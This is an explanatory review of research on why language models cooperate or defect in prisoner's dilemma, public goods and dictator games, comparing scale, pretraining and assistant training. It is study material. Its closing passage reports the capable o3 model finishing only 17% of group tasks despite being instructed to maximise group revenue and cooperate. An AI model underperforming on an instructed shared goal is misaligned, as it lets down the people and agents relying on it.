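# Helpfulness training or scale: where language models' cooperative behaviour comes from

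## The question, the games and the stages of training

Large language models are programs that learn to write by predicting text. The ones behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have also been trained in how to respond to people. For several years researchers have had these models play the games that behavioural economists use on human volunteers. Many of the games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting (taking the selfish action) but all do better if all cooperate. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players. Someone who cares only about their own points should defect, at least when they play only once, but chat models often cooperate.

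Language models vary widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. The cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player takes the cooperative action, ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once. The last round of a ten-round game is more informative than the average because nobody can punish a defection there. Human cooperation has usually fallen to between 10% and 20% by then, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57% of the time.

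Some much smaller models are even more cooperative. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open chat models over 100 rounds, either with one fixed partner or with a partner who supposedly changed. Human volunteers had cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. The study was small and the models were told they were human decision-makers, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

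There are also plenty of exceptions. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that the original GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who had defected once. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), covers work in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and Llama 3 did not. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points in four one-shot social dilemmas. Five almost always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. The instruction probably matters, but it can't be the only cause, since Gao and Raffo also told their models to maximise points.

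The question is what in the making of language models leads some to cooperate against their apparent interest and others not to. Two obvious candidates are size and assistant training, but commercial models tend to differ in both at once. In Affonso's data, Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated 39 to 40% of the time and its frontier models 69 to 72%. The gap could reflect capability, but it could equally reflect whatever else Anthropic does differently when it trains the two tiers.

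The answer matters to Cooperative AI, a research field that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds such work, asks whether each research direction is "likely to be done anyway". If cooperation simply came with capability, the field would need little dedicated effort, because developers pursue capability regardless. If it comes from training models to be helpful, it depends on choices that developers made for other reasons. In the Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli expects that harmlessness and helpfulness training is the main influence on current models' tendencies, and that we can therefore learn little from those tendencies about future agents trained differently.

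### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Affonso used the standard payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally called the temptation (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers often also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

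Defection dominates in a single round, meaning that it earns a player more whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3, and if the partner defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate only if they don't know when the game will end. If they know there are ten rounds, round ten is a one-shot game, so both defect in it. Cooperating in round nine can't change that, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits John Nash with distinguishing this case from the indefinitely repeated game, in his comments on an early experiment whose subjects had not defected, although theory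 predicted they would.

An indefinitely repeated game has a continuation probability, δ: after every round, another follows with probability δ. Suppose both players use a strategy known as grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects T once and then P in every later round:

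T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Defecting later doesn't help, because a player faces the same comparison in every round as long as both have cooperated so far. The threat is also credible, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who will defect for ever.

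The threshold depends on the payoffs. Gao and Raffo used a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, which lowers the threshold to one third. Tewolde and colleagues used payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give a threshold of 0.5 again. Their repeated games had a continuation probability of 0.8, well above that threshold.

Clearing the threshold makes cooperation possible for self-interested players, but not inevitable. If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing course, whatever the value of δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 2,415 human subjects and found that people respond to the continuation probability mostly after practice. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that first-round cooperation in a subject's first repeated game is 49% when δ is about 0.1 and 62% when it is about 0.9. By the fifteenth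 game, the figures are 20% and 81%. They also found that people cooperate less when S, the payoff for being cheated, is lower, although the formula above doesn't include S. People evidently worry about whether their partner will cooperate at all.

In experiments on language models, what cooperation shows depends on the design of the game. A selfish player may well cooperate in a long game with no announced end, but self-interest in points can't explain cooperation in a one-shot game or in the known last round of a longer one. Affonso's last-round figure is therefore better evidence of something beyond self-interest than the headline rate of 71.5%. But Affonso concedes that the models may simply not apply backward induction when they decide whether to cooperate.

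Two other games are common. One is the public goods game, in which each player either keeps an endowment or puts it into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Tewolde and colleagues used three players with one point each and a multiplier of 1.5, so a contributed point returns only half a point to its owner. Each player ends with 1.5 points if all three contribute and 1 point if nobody does. If only two contribute, they end with 1 point each and the third player ends with 2. As with defection in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who keeps the point ends with more than by contributing it, whatever the others do.

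In the simpler dictator game, a proposer divides a sum and the receiver has to accept. A self-interested proposer gives nothing, but Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) note in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* that people routinely give significantly more. The game isn't a social dilemma, since whatever the receiver gains, the proposer loses. It is useful because the receiver can't retaliate, so a gift in a one-shot game reflects generosity or a sense of fairness rather than strategy (or, in a language model, a habit of producing fair-sounding answers).

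### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages, and the experiments in later sections depend on comparing a model before and after one of them.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer trains a neural network to predict what comes next in that text, which produces a base model. A base model has no particular role. Given the rules of a game, it continues the document, perhaps with a move, or perhaps with another question, as if the rules were part of an exam. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to shape how the model responds.

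Post-training normally starts with demonstration training, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns by prediction, but now from examples of requests paired with the responses the developer wants. In preference training, which follows, the model produces several responses, people or another model judge which is better, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model to the human judgements and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. Together, these stages produce the assistant persona, the helpful and polite character that a chat model plays by default.

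Many recent models also go through reasoning training. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the answer is correct, typically on maths or programming problems. This training makes models more capable without making them larger, and it has no obvious connection to cooperation.

Some developers release the intermediate versions, which makes clean comparisons possible. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) assembled seven families of open models, each with a base version, a version after demonstration training and a version after preference or reward training. Versions within a family share an architecture and a size, so a difference in their play must come from the training in between. However, comparing a late version with the base model measures the cumulative effect of all the stages so far, not the effect of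 the last one, as *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) makes explicit about its own results. Each of Liu and colleagues' families also appears at only one size, between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), so their design can isolate the effect of training but not of scale.

### Disposition and competence

A cooperation rate measures how often a player chooses to cooperate, which is a different property from how good the player is at cooperating.

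A cooperative disposition is the tendency to choose the cooperative action when the alternative is also available. Cooperative competence is the ability to bring about mutually beneficial outcomes and to protect them, including by responding well to partners who defect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* makes nearly the same distinction between what a system tends to do and what it can do. It warns against mistaking pure altruism for cooperativeness, since few people would deploy an agent that cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma whatever happens to it. Exploitability, which is measured separately, is how much partners can take from such an agent. Competence includes reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who defect. Dafoe and colleagues focus mostly on competence.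 Their list of cooperative capabilities covers understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions, and they take the agents' basic preferences as given.

A model can have either property without the other, and *CoopEval* has examples of both cases. On a scale where 0 is what the players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates, the six models averaged 0.07 in the plain one-shot games. When Tewolde and colleagues let the same models propose and sign contracts that attached payments to actions, the average rose to 0.80. The models had almost no disposition to cooperate unprompted, but most of them could reach cooperative outcomes when the rules gave them a selfish reason to. GPT-4o, in contrast, cooperated in about half of its decisions in most of the plain games but performed worst overall. Its cooperation rate alone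 might suggest goodwill, but in its written reasoning it sometimes identified the dominant action correctly and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Tilli argues more generally that a model's "cooperation" may be strategic incompetence if the model isn't good at pursuing any goal. So a rise or fall in cooperation with model size is ambiguous until we know whether the smaller model could follow the game.

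### Four hypotheses

The candidate explanations make different predictions once an experimenter varies size and training stage separately.

The first explanation is scale. Affonso suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in their pretraining text. If scale is the cause, larger base models should cooperate more than smaller ones, even without assistant training.

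Assistant training is the second candidate. Post-training rewards helpful responses and penalises failures to coordinate with what the user intends, which *Traces of Social Competence* treats as a possible pressure towards cooperation (its own experiments concern reasoning about other people's beliefs, not social dilemmas). If this explanation is right, the tuned version of a model should cooperate much more than the base version. But an assistant learns to help the user, who usually isn't the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. If the user says to maximise points, a strictly helpful assistant defects. Helpfulness training therefore produces cooperation only if it also makes the model friendly towards whoever else is in the game.

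A third possibility is that pretraining text alone makes models cooperative. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, explicitly as interpretation, that models absorb a cooperative bias from human writing because its tone is mostly cooperative. If so, base models should already cooperate without any tuning. But one could just as easily argue for the opposite bias, because much of the writing about the prisoner's dilemma explains why rational players defect.

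Finally, size and tuning may interact. A small tuned model might learn the assistant's manners without applying them to a choice between "Option J" and "Option F", while a larger one might do both. Cooperation would then increase with size only in tuned models, which is the pattern Chan and colleagues reported when they first compared tuned and untuned models across sizes.

| Suspected cause | Base models, small to large | Base to tuned, same size | Tuned models, small to large |
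|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Rises | Little change | Rises |
| Assistant training | Flat | Jumps | Little change |
| Pretraining text | High throughout | Little change | High throughout |
| Size and tuning together | Flat | Jumps more in larger models | Rises |

Real results may not match a single row. More than one cause can operate, and a large base model may imitate cooperative text better than a small one does, which would make the effects of scale and pretraining text hard to separate. Developers may also tune their large models differently from their small ones, so even the last column doesn't test size alone. Reasoning training helps here because it raises capability without changing size. If capability itself made models cooperative, reasoning models should cooperate more than the versions they came from.

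A base model that picks an option at random, regardless of the payoffs, cooperates 50% of the time, which is more than people do in a one-shot game. A base model's results therefore count as evidence for the pretraining hypothesis only if it cooperates more than half the time and still prefers the cooperative action when the experimenter swaps the labels.

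## What models do in these games before assistant training

### Making a base model play

To get a base model to play a game, an experimenter has to write a document in which the next word is a move. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) did this with base models from 23 families in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They wrote out the rules and the rounds so far, then started a data record with a field named "decision" and an opening quotation mark, so that the natural continuation was one of the permitted actions.

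They didn't let the models write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which can be a fragment of a word), and an experimenter can simply look up the two that matter. Suppose a model gives "cooperate" 45% and "defect" 15%, with the other 40% spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Its relative preference for cooperating is

P(cooperate) / [P(cooperate) + P(defect)] = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

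The formula's result is meaningful only if the two action words hold most of the probability. If their probabilities are 2% and 1%, the formula gives 0.67, even though the model was almost certainly going to write something else. Shapira and colleagues therefore dropped a pair of models from a game if either model put, on average, less than 80% of its probability on the action words. When they replaced the data record at the end of the prompt with a looser ending, the action words' share in base models fell from about 90% to below 10%.

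Liu and colleagues instead had each model write a rationale before it picked an action label, which is closer to real play. With this method, base models cooperate more in long games than their tuned versions do. But a base model's rationale is also just a plausible continuation, and its choice then depends on whatever the rationale happens to contain.

Prompt format also makes it hard to compare a base model with its tuned version. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers between the turns, but a base model's training data may not have included them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B produces gibberish when prompted in chat format. If each model gets the format that suits it, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of format. If both get plain text, the tuned model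 is working outside the format its developers tuned it for. Shapira and colleagues tried both approaches, and their main result held each time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted more than 10,000 decisions by human players. In games with several rounds, the base model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated coordination game combined, the base model did better in 81 of 94. In one-shot games, the tuned model did better in 57 of 71. The researchers' explanation is that tuning pushes models towards behaviour people approve of, while base models keep more of how people respond to each other over time, such as by retaliating.

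If that is right, pretraining teaches expectations about how people react to one another more than it teaches cooperativeness. We can't infer from this result how often a base model cooperates, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. A model that overestimated cooperation by 20 points in every situation would score as well as one that estimated it correctly.

A base model's "choice" is hard to interpret because its probabilities estimate how a document continues. A high probability for "cooperate" could arise without any preference about points, because people in such documents tend to cooperate, because the word is common near the phrase "prisoner's dilemma", or because the prompt listed it first.

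### Reading Llama-3-8B layer by layer

In *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) examined the internal workings of Meta's Llama-3-8B, in its base and instruction-tuned versions, while it was choosing. The same study also appears under the title *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. The only Nash equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so "Nash play" here means defecting.

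Llama-3-8B processes text in 32 layers. At each position in the text it holds a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. After the last layer, a fixed conversion turns the list into one score for each word in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities. The logit lens is a way of looking at the unfinished work: the researcher takes the list after, say, layer 20 and applies the final conversion early, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. Repeating this at every layer shows how the balance between "Cooperate" and "Defect" develops. If z is a word's score, the lens reading at a given layer is

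P(Cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_Defect − z_Cooperate)).

A reading of 0.5 means equal scores, and 0.99 means "Cooperate" leads by about 4.6 points. Readings from early layers may be unreliable, because training doesn't require a half-finished list to make sense under the final conversion. The reading after the last layer doesn't have this problem, since it is the model's actual output.

The prompt describes the model as a rational agent whose goal is to maximise its own cumulative payoff. It names the game, gives the standard payoffs, lists an invented history of earlier rounds, and requires an answer of exactly one word. It also includes the remark "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal" (meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other), which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge as a confound. The remark saves the model from having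 to work out the equilibrium, but it is also a recommendation of sorts to cooperate.

In the base model, the reading for "Cooperate" passes 0.60 by layer 13, peaks near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and stays there to the end. In the tuned model, the reading also rises in the late layers, peaking at 0.952 at layer 30, but then falls to 0.393 in the final layers. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the cooperative tendency exists before instruction tuning and that tuning restrains it.

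This is the reverse of what the assistant-training hypothesis predicts, but the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured the base model with an earlier set of prompts and didn't repeat the measurement after they revised their procedure. The two models can therefore be compared like for like only on the earlier prompts, where the base model's reading was 0.99 and the tuned model's ended at 0.71, which still leans towards cooperating. Whether tuning weakens the lean or reverses it seems to depend on the prompts.

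The final reading for the larger tuned model, Llama-3-70B, also changed, from 0.452 under the old prompts to 0.821 under the new ones. So tuning doesn't always produce the late correction seen in the small tuned model. The 70B model has no base reading for comparison.

These readings also don't predict how the tuned model plays. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos analysed its layers using plain text but ran their games in the chat format. In those games the tuned 8B model, playing against a copy of itself and answering without any reasoning, cooperated in only about 2% of rounds, far less than a reading of 0.393 would suggest. The two figures needn't agree, since the histories differ as well as the format.

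One of the study's checks points to a likely reason. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the tuned model continue some of the plain-text prompts, always taking the most probable next token. It wrote "Please respond with your answer", which names neither action, so the readings in such a case compare two words that the model wasn't about to write. If another token was more probable than either action word, the two action words together had less than two thirds of the probability, which is below the 80% that Shapira and colleagues require.

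Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activations whether the player took the Nash action. For the tuned model, the classifiers were barely better than chance. For the base model, they were right 95% of the time at every layer, which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos interpreted in the first version of the study as a sign that the base model clearly represents the Nash action and overrides it. But if nearly all the examples had the same answer, a classifier could score 95% by always guessing it. That would also explain why accuracy was just as high at the first layer, before the model has done any real processing.

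To test for a causal effect, the researchers directly changed the tuned 8B model's internal activations, pushing them along a direction meant to correspond to cooperation. A modest push one way raised the final reading for "Defect" to 0.995, and a larger push the other way raised the reading for "Cooperate" to 0.821. The model's choice can evidently be changed without retraining.

It is less clear that they found *the* cooperation direction. When they derived it again from three sets of prompts, the three new directions nearly matched each other but were almost at right angles to the original. At the strength where the original direction had raised cooperation to 0.821, the new ones gave 0.120, 0.464 and 0.179, compared with 0.376 with no push. One of three random directions gave 0.684. The new directions produced cooperation when the push was four times as strong, but at that strength the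 original direction had reduced the model's text to repeated nonsense characters.

All of these interventions were on the tuned 8B model, so they can't show where the base model's lean comes from. The study's first version reported that switching off five attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) had no effect. These were the heads that attended most to the partner's past moves, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos later found that their code had never switched them off. To their credit, they documented this and other corrections in detail, but I would put little weight on the study's exact figures. The remaining finding is that one base model leans strongly towards the word "Cooperate" in one kind of prompt, and a tuned version leans that way less.

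### Changing the words

That leaves open whether the models lean towards cooperating or towards the word itself. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this by having tuned models play the game. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, with no room to reason before answering, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B each cooperated with a copy of themselves in every round of all ten 50-round games. They did the same when they always chose their most probable answer. These results alone would suggest that all three models are firmly cooperative.

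The pattern no longer held when Circle and Square replaced Cooperate and Defect as the labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then generated 48 games with random payoffs and the same neutral labels. Six of these games were social dilemmas, in which the three models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

One of the six looks like this, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner: Square | Partner: Circle |
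|---|---|---|
| **Square** | 5, 6 | 7, 2 |
| **Circle** | 4, 8 | 6, 7 |

Square is the dominant action for both players, yet both do better if they both choose Circle than if they both choose Square. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, but nothing in the wording indicates this, so a player has to work out from the payoffs which action is cooperative.

Another six of the random games make a useful control. In these, too, each player has a dominant action, but no other outcome would be better for both, so there is no cooperative reason to avoid it. A player who still avoids it is making a mistake. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos score play by its distance from the equilibrium, where 0 means that both players always take the equilibrium action and 2 means that neither ever does. In a dilemma, 2 is therefore full cooperation. Averaging their results over each group of six gives the following:

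| Tuned model | Dilemma with "Cooperate" and "Defect" | Six neutral dilemmas | Six neutral games without a dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Qwen2.5-72B is the clearest case. It almost always finds the dominant action when there is no dilemma, and usually takes it in the neutral dilemmas too, so it can work out its best action from a table of payoffs. But when the prompt uses the word "Cooperate", it cooperates every time, even though the prompt explicitly includes the fact that the equilibrium is for both players to defect.

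Llama-3-70B's results are harder to interpret. It fairly often deviates from the dominant action even when doing so helps nobody, so some of its apparent cooperation in the neutral dilemmas is probably error. Still, all four models deviate more in the dilemmas than in the control games. Six games of each kind are too few to tell whether this is because the models retain some preference for outcomes that are good for both players or because dilemmas are harder to work out.

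The small Llama-3-8B does the opposite of the others, defecting when the actions have their usual names and cooperating more when they don't. Its average is also misleading, because the model cooperated in nearly every round of the game shown above but in a tenth of rounds or fewer in two of the other dilemmas. Qwen2.5-72B's behaviour in one dilemma depended on how the researchers chose its answers. It mostly defected when they sampled answers at random according to their probabilities, but cooperated in almost every round when they always took the most probable one.

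A disposition to cooperate should persist when the labels change, because the payoffs and the other player's interests stay the same. Competence should be even less affected, since it depends on working out which action helps whom. The three larger models' behaviour looks more like a learned response to a word with strong moral associations. That response could still matter in practice if people describe a situation to an AI agent in terms of cooperation and betrayal. But the options of an agent that is setting prices or sharing a server with other agents usually won't be labelled that way.

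The neutral prompts removed the name of the game and the remark about its equilibrium as well as the two labels, and the random games have different payoffs, so we can't attribute the difference in the table to the labels alone. The models in that comparison were also tuned, and nobody has shown that base Llama-3-8B would still reach 0.99 if the cooperative action were called Circle. Without that test, its result is only partial evidence for the pretraining hypothesis.

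### Base models that have already read assistant text

Comparing a base model with its tuned version also assumes that the base model hasn't learned to behave like an assistant, which is doubtful for recent models. Developers collect pretraining data from the web, which has accumulated a lot of text written by chat models since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, and notes that one can't rule out that Llama or Mistral was trained on other models' output.

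Some developers add such text on purpose. According to the technical report for Qwen2, Alibaba mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the other pretraining data. The discussion beneath *Base LLMs refuse too* quotes this report. The post is an online write-up of experiments in which three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. The base version of Qwen 1.5 also handled the chat format without trouble, unlike the Qwen3 model that produced gibberish.

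More recent work builds instruction training into pretraining itself. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes turning ordinary documents into pairs of instructions and answers, up to about 300 billion tokens, and pretraining models on those pairs instead of the original text. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a single training stage, in which the model learns from the pretraining text to follow instructions and answer in a set format. With this recipe, there is no model from before assistant training to compare with the final one.

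The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a parallel case in which contaminated base models misled researchers. Several teams reported that reinforcement learning improved the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models at maths. But even random rewards could raise some scores, which should only happen if the base model had already seen very similar problems. The training had brought out something already in the models, though the researchers couldn't tell exactly what or why.

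Contamination makes base models resemble tuned ones, which would hide part of any effect tuning has on cooperation. It could also be the source of a base model's cooperation, in which case it would be wrong to call the cause "pretraining". Both are possible for Llama-3-8B because it dates from 2024.

The second possibility, assistant text in the pretraining data, doesn't obviously explain why the base model leans towards cooperation more than the assistant made from it. It could if the text came from assistants more cooperative than Llama 3, which is plausible because GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, cooperated more than people do. I still think ordinary human writing about the prisoner's dilemma is the simpler explanation, because there is so much of it and it so often presents cooperation as the better outcome.

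Base models from before ChatGPT could help to settle this. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested one of them, Meta's first LLaMA 7B, and found that it still refused about half of the harmful requests, though in short, blunt sentences unlike a chat model's. Ordinary text was evidently enough to teach a crude form of refusal, and the same could be true of cooperation. But the models whose training text is free of ChatGPT's output are also weak. LLaMA sometimes just repeated the instruction, and a model that does that with a request in plain English may not understand a payoff table well.

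## Whether larger and more capable models cooperate more

In 2020, before ChatGPT, OpenAI released the base model GPT-3 in several sizes. It later added "instruct" versions tuned to follow requests. Chan and colleagues gave both kinds the same written dilemmas and found that larger instruct models were more likely to cooperate, while size made little difference among the base models. Size also made little difference for UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions but not to act as an assistant.

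If that contrast is sound, larger models cooperate more than smaller ones only after fine-tuning. But the result is based on unreliable data, and later studies of model size have found conflicting results.

### How solid the GPT-3 result is

Chan and colleagues had paid writers and a language model invent realistic situations. Numerical payoffs were hard to write stories around, so the researchers replaced them with three conditions: both parties prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each does better by defecting no matter what the other does, and one party's gain from defecting comes at the other's expense. In one of the resulting prisoner's dilemmas, Microsoft and Apple decide whether to share patents, and in another, the east and west coasts of the United States decide whether to attack each other. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers compared the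 probabilities of the permitted answers.

Of the 182 prisoner's dilemmas in the final dataset, 136 were written by the language model. Three contractors checked each of these, and the researchers then rechecked 20. They disagreed with the contractors' majority verdict on at least one question in 85% of those 20. A single wrong answer was enough to count as a disagreement, but the most common mistake was about whether the incentives made sense at all. The 46 human-written scenarios are more reliable because the researchers edited them by hand, though they discarded 34 of the original 80, many of which described a different game.

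One of those other games was the stag hunt, in which even a selfish player could well cooperate, because cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. If many of the machine-written scenarios were stag hunts, the trend with size might only mean that larger tuned models interpret them more accurately. The patent scenario also uses the word "cooperate" repeatedly, and tuned models' choices can depend heavily on that word.

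The trend may also partly reflect newer post-training rather than size. Chan and colleagues ordered the instruct models from smallest to largest, but they placed successive versions of the largest one, text-davinci, at the top end. Those versions differ in how OpenAI trained them.

The other games suggest that "cooperative" may be the wrong word for what increased. In these games, larger instruct models gave the answer that most people would call fair. They split money more equally, recommended more proportionate punishments, and more often rejected stingy offers in a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but in this version the proposer kept their share regardless, so a responder who rejected an offer only gave up their own share. Chan and colleagues define cooperation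 as maximising total welfare, and by that definition the larger models became less cooperative here.

The models also did not seem to work out the strategy. Their answers did not differ significantly between one-shot and indefinitely repeated scenarios, although the difference should matter a great deal to a self-interested player. When the researchers asked text-davinci-003 to advise one of the parties, its first recommendation was cooperative in 29 of 36 conversations. They argued against its advice each time, sometimes by calling the other party an enemy, and it changed its recommendation in only 12. These results show a fairly strong disposition to recommend cooperation but provide little evidence of competence.

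### Size within a model family

A better test of scale is to compare models of different sizes from the same developer and generation. Affonso tested several such groups. The developers don't publish the models' sizes, so the order below relies on product names and prices:

| Generation | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Nano, 15.1% | Mini, 38.5% | GPT-4.1, 53.7% |
| GPT-5 | Nano, 1.5% | Mini, 6.3% | |
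| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, 39.8% | Sonnet, 69.0% | Opus, 70.4% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, 56.8% | | Pro, 56.2% |

Cooperation rises with size in three of the four groups, though it barely differs between Sonnet and Opus. In the Gemini group, it doesn't rise at all.

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look because the models faced different partners. Affonso had 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, play each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat (which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move). To save money, Affonso had the nine frontier models play only the fixed strategies, and only once per game and strategy. Claude Opus 4.5's partners had cooperated in the previous round 73% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's. Both models cooperate much more after a partner has cooperated. If Haiku had met Opus's mix of cooperation and defection and reacted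 to each as it actually did, its cooperation rate would have been about 14 points higher, which is nearly half the gap between the two models.

The correction is rough because partners such as tit-for-tat respond to the model's own moves, so Opus's cooperation may have prompted some of the cooperation it received. The safest comparisons are between OpenAI's Nano and Mini models, which faced the same range of partners. Mini, the larger model, cooperated more than Nano by 23 points in the GPT-4.1 generation and 5 points in the GPT-5 generation.

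The forum post *LLMs play prisoner’s Dilemma* reports a similar pattern in a much broader tournament of about 10,000 repeated games among more than 100 models. Larger models consistently defected less than smaller ones in the same series. However, each pair of models played an average of only about two games. The post also gives no defection rates, so readers can't tell how large the typical difference was. The result still makes it less likely that Affonso's pattern is limited to a few OpenAI and Anthropic models.

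Open models are useful here because their sizes are public. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each playing copies of itself for ten rounds. The table gives sizes in billions of parameters. The last column measures how far the model's choices are from those of human players in a game of strategic reasoning, with 0 meaning an identical distribution. In that game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the other player.

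| Qwen3 size | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given in the last public goods round | Distance from human choices in the 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 0.58 |
| 14 | 85% | 50% | 0.22 |
| 32 | 95% | 0% | 0.06 |

Only the last column improves steadily with size. In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest model never cooperates, the next smallest always does, and cooperation stays high in the larger models. In the public goods game, cooperation falls as the models get larger, and the largest gives nothing. In Alibaba's earlier Qwen2.5, by contrast, the larger of two models gave more in the last public goods round (79%, compared with 48%).

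These figures don't clearly show a general disposition to cooperate. The smallest Qwen3 model never cooperates in one social dilemma and gives everything away in the other, which looks more like a fixed habit in each game than a view about other players. These habits also depend on the order in which the actions are listed. When Bin Tareaf reversed that order, the 14-billion-parameter model's cooperation fell by 58 points, far more than the differences among the three larger sizes. A graph of cooperation against size would therefore have looked very different if the experiment had used the other order.

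Affonso randomised the order of the options and labelled them with neutral letters, so the rise in cooperation from Nano to Mini is unlikely to be an artefact of option order or labelling. On balance, larger tuned models seem to cooperate more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, at least in some families, but this doesn't establish that they do so in social dilemmas in general.

### Capability without willingness

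Size is only a proxy for capability, and in a social dilemma a capable model may defect because it has understood the incentives. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests models in a setting with no such incentive to defect. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Agents can look up who has a piece, ask for it, and send out their own pieces any number of times. A sender neither gains nor loses by sharing, because it keeps its copy and earns revenue only from the tasks it submits itself. Every agent is instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue and to cooperate.

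The right policy is to ask for everything you need, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that does this finishes about 204 tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 79% as many and OpenAI's o3-mini finished 50%, but the more capable o3 finished only 17%.

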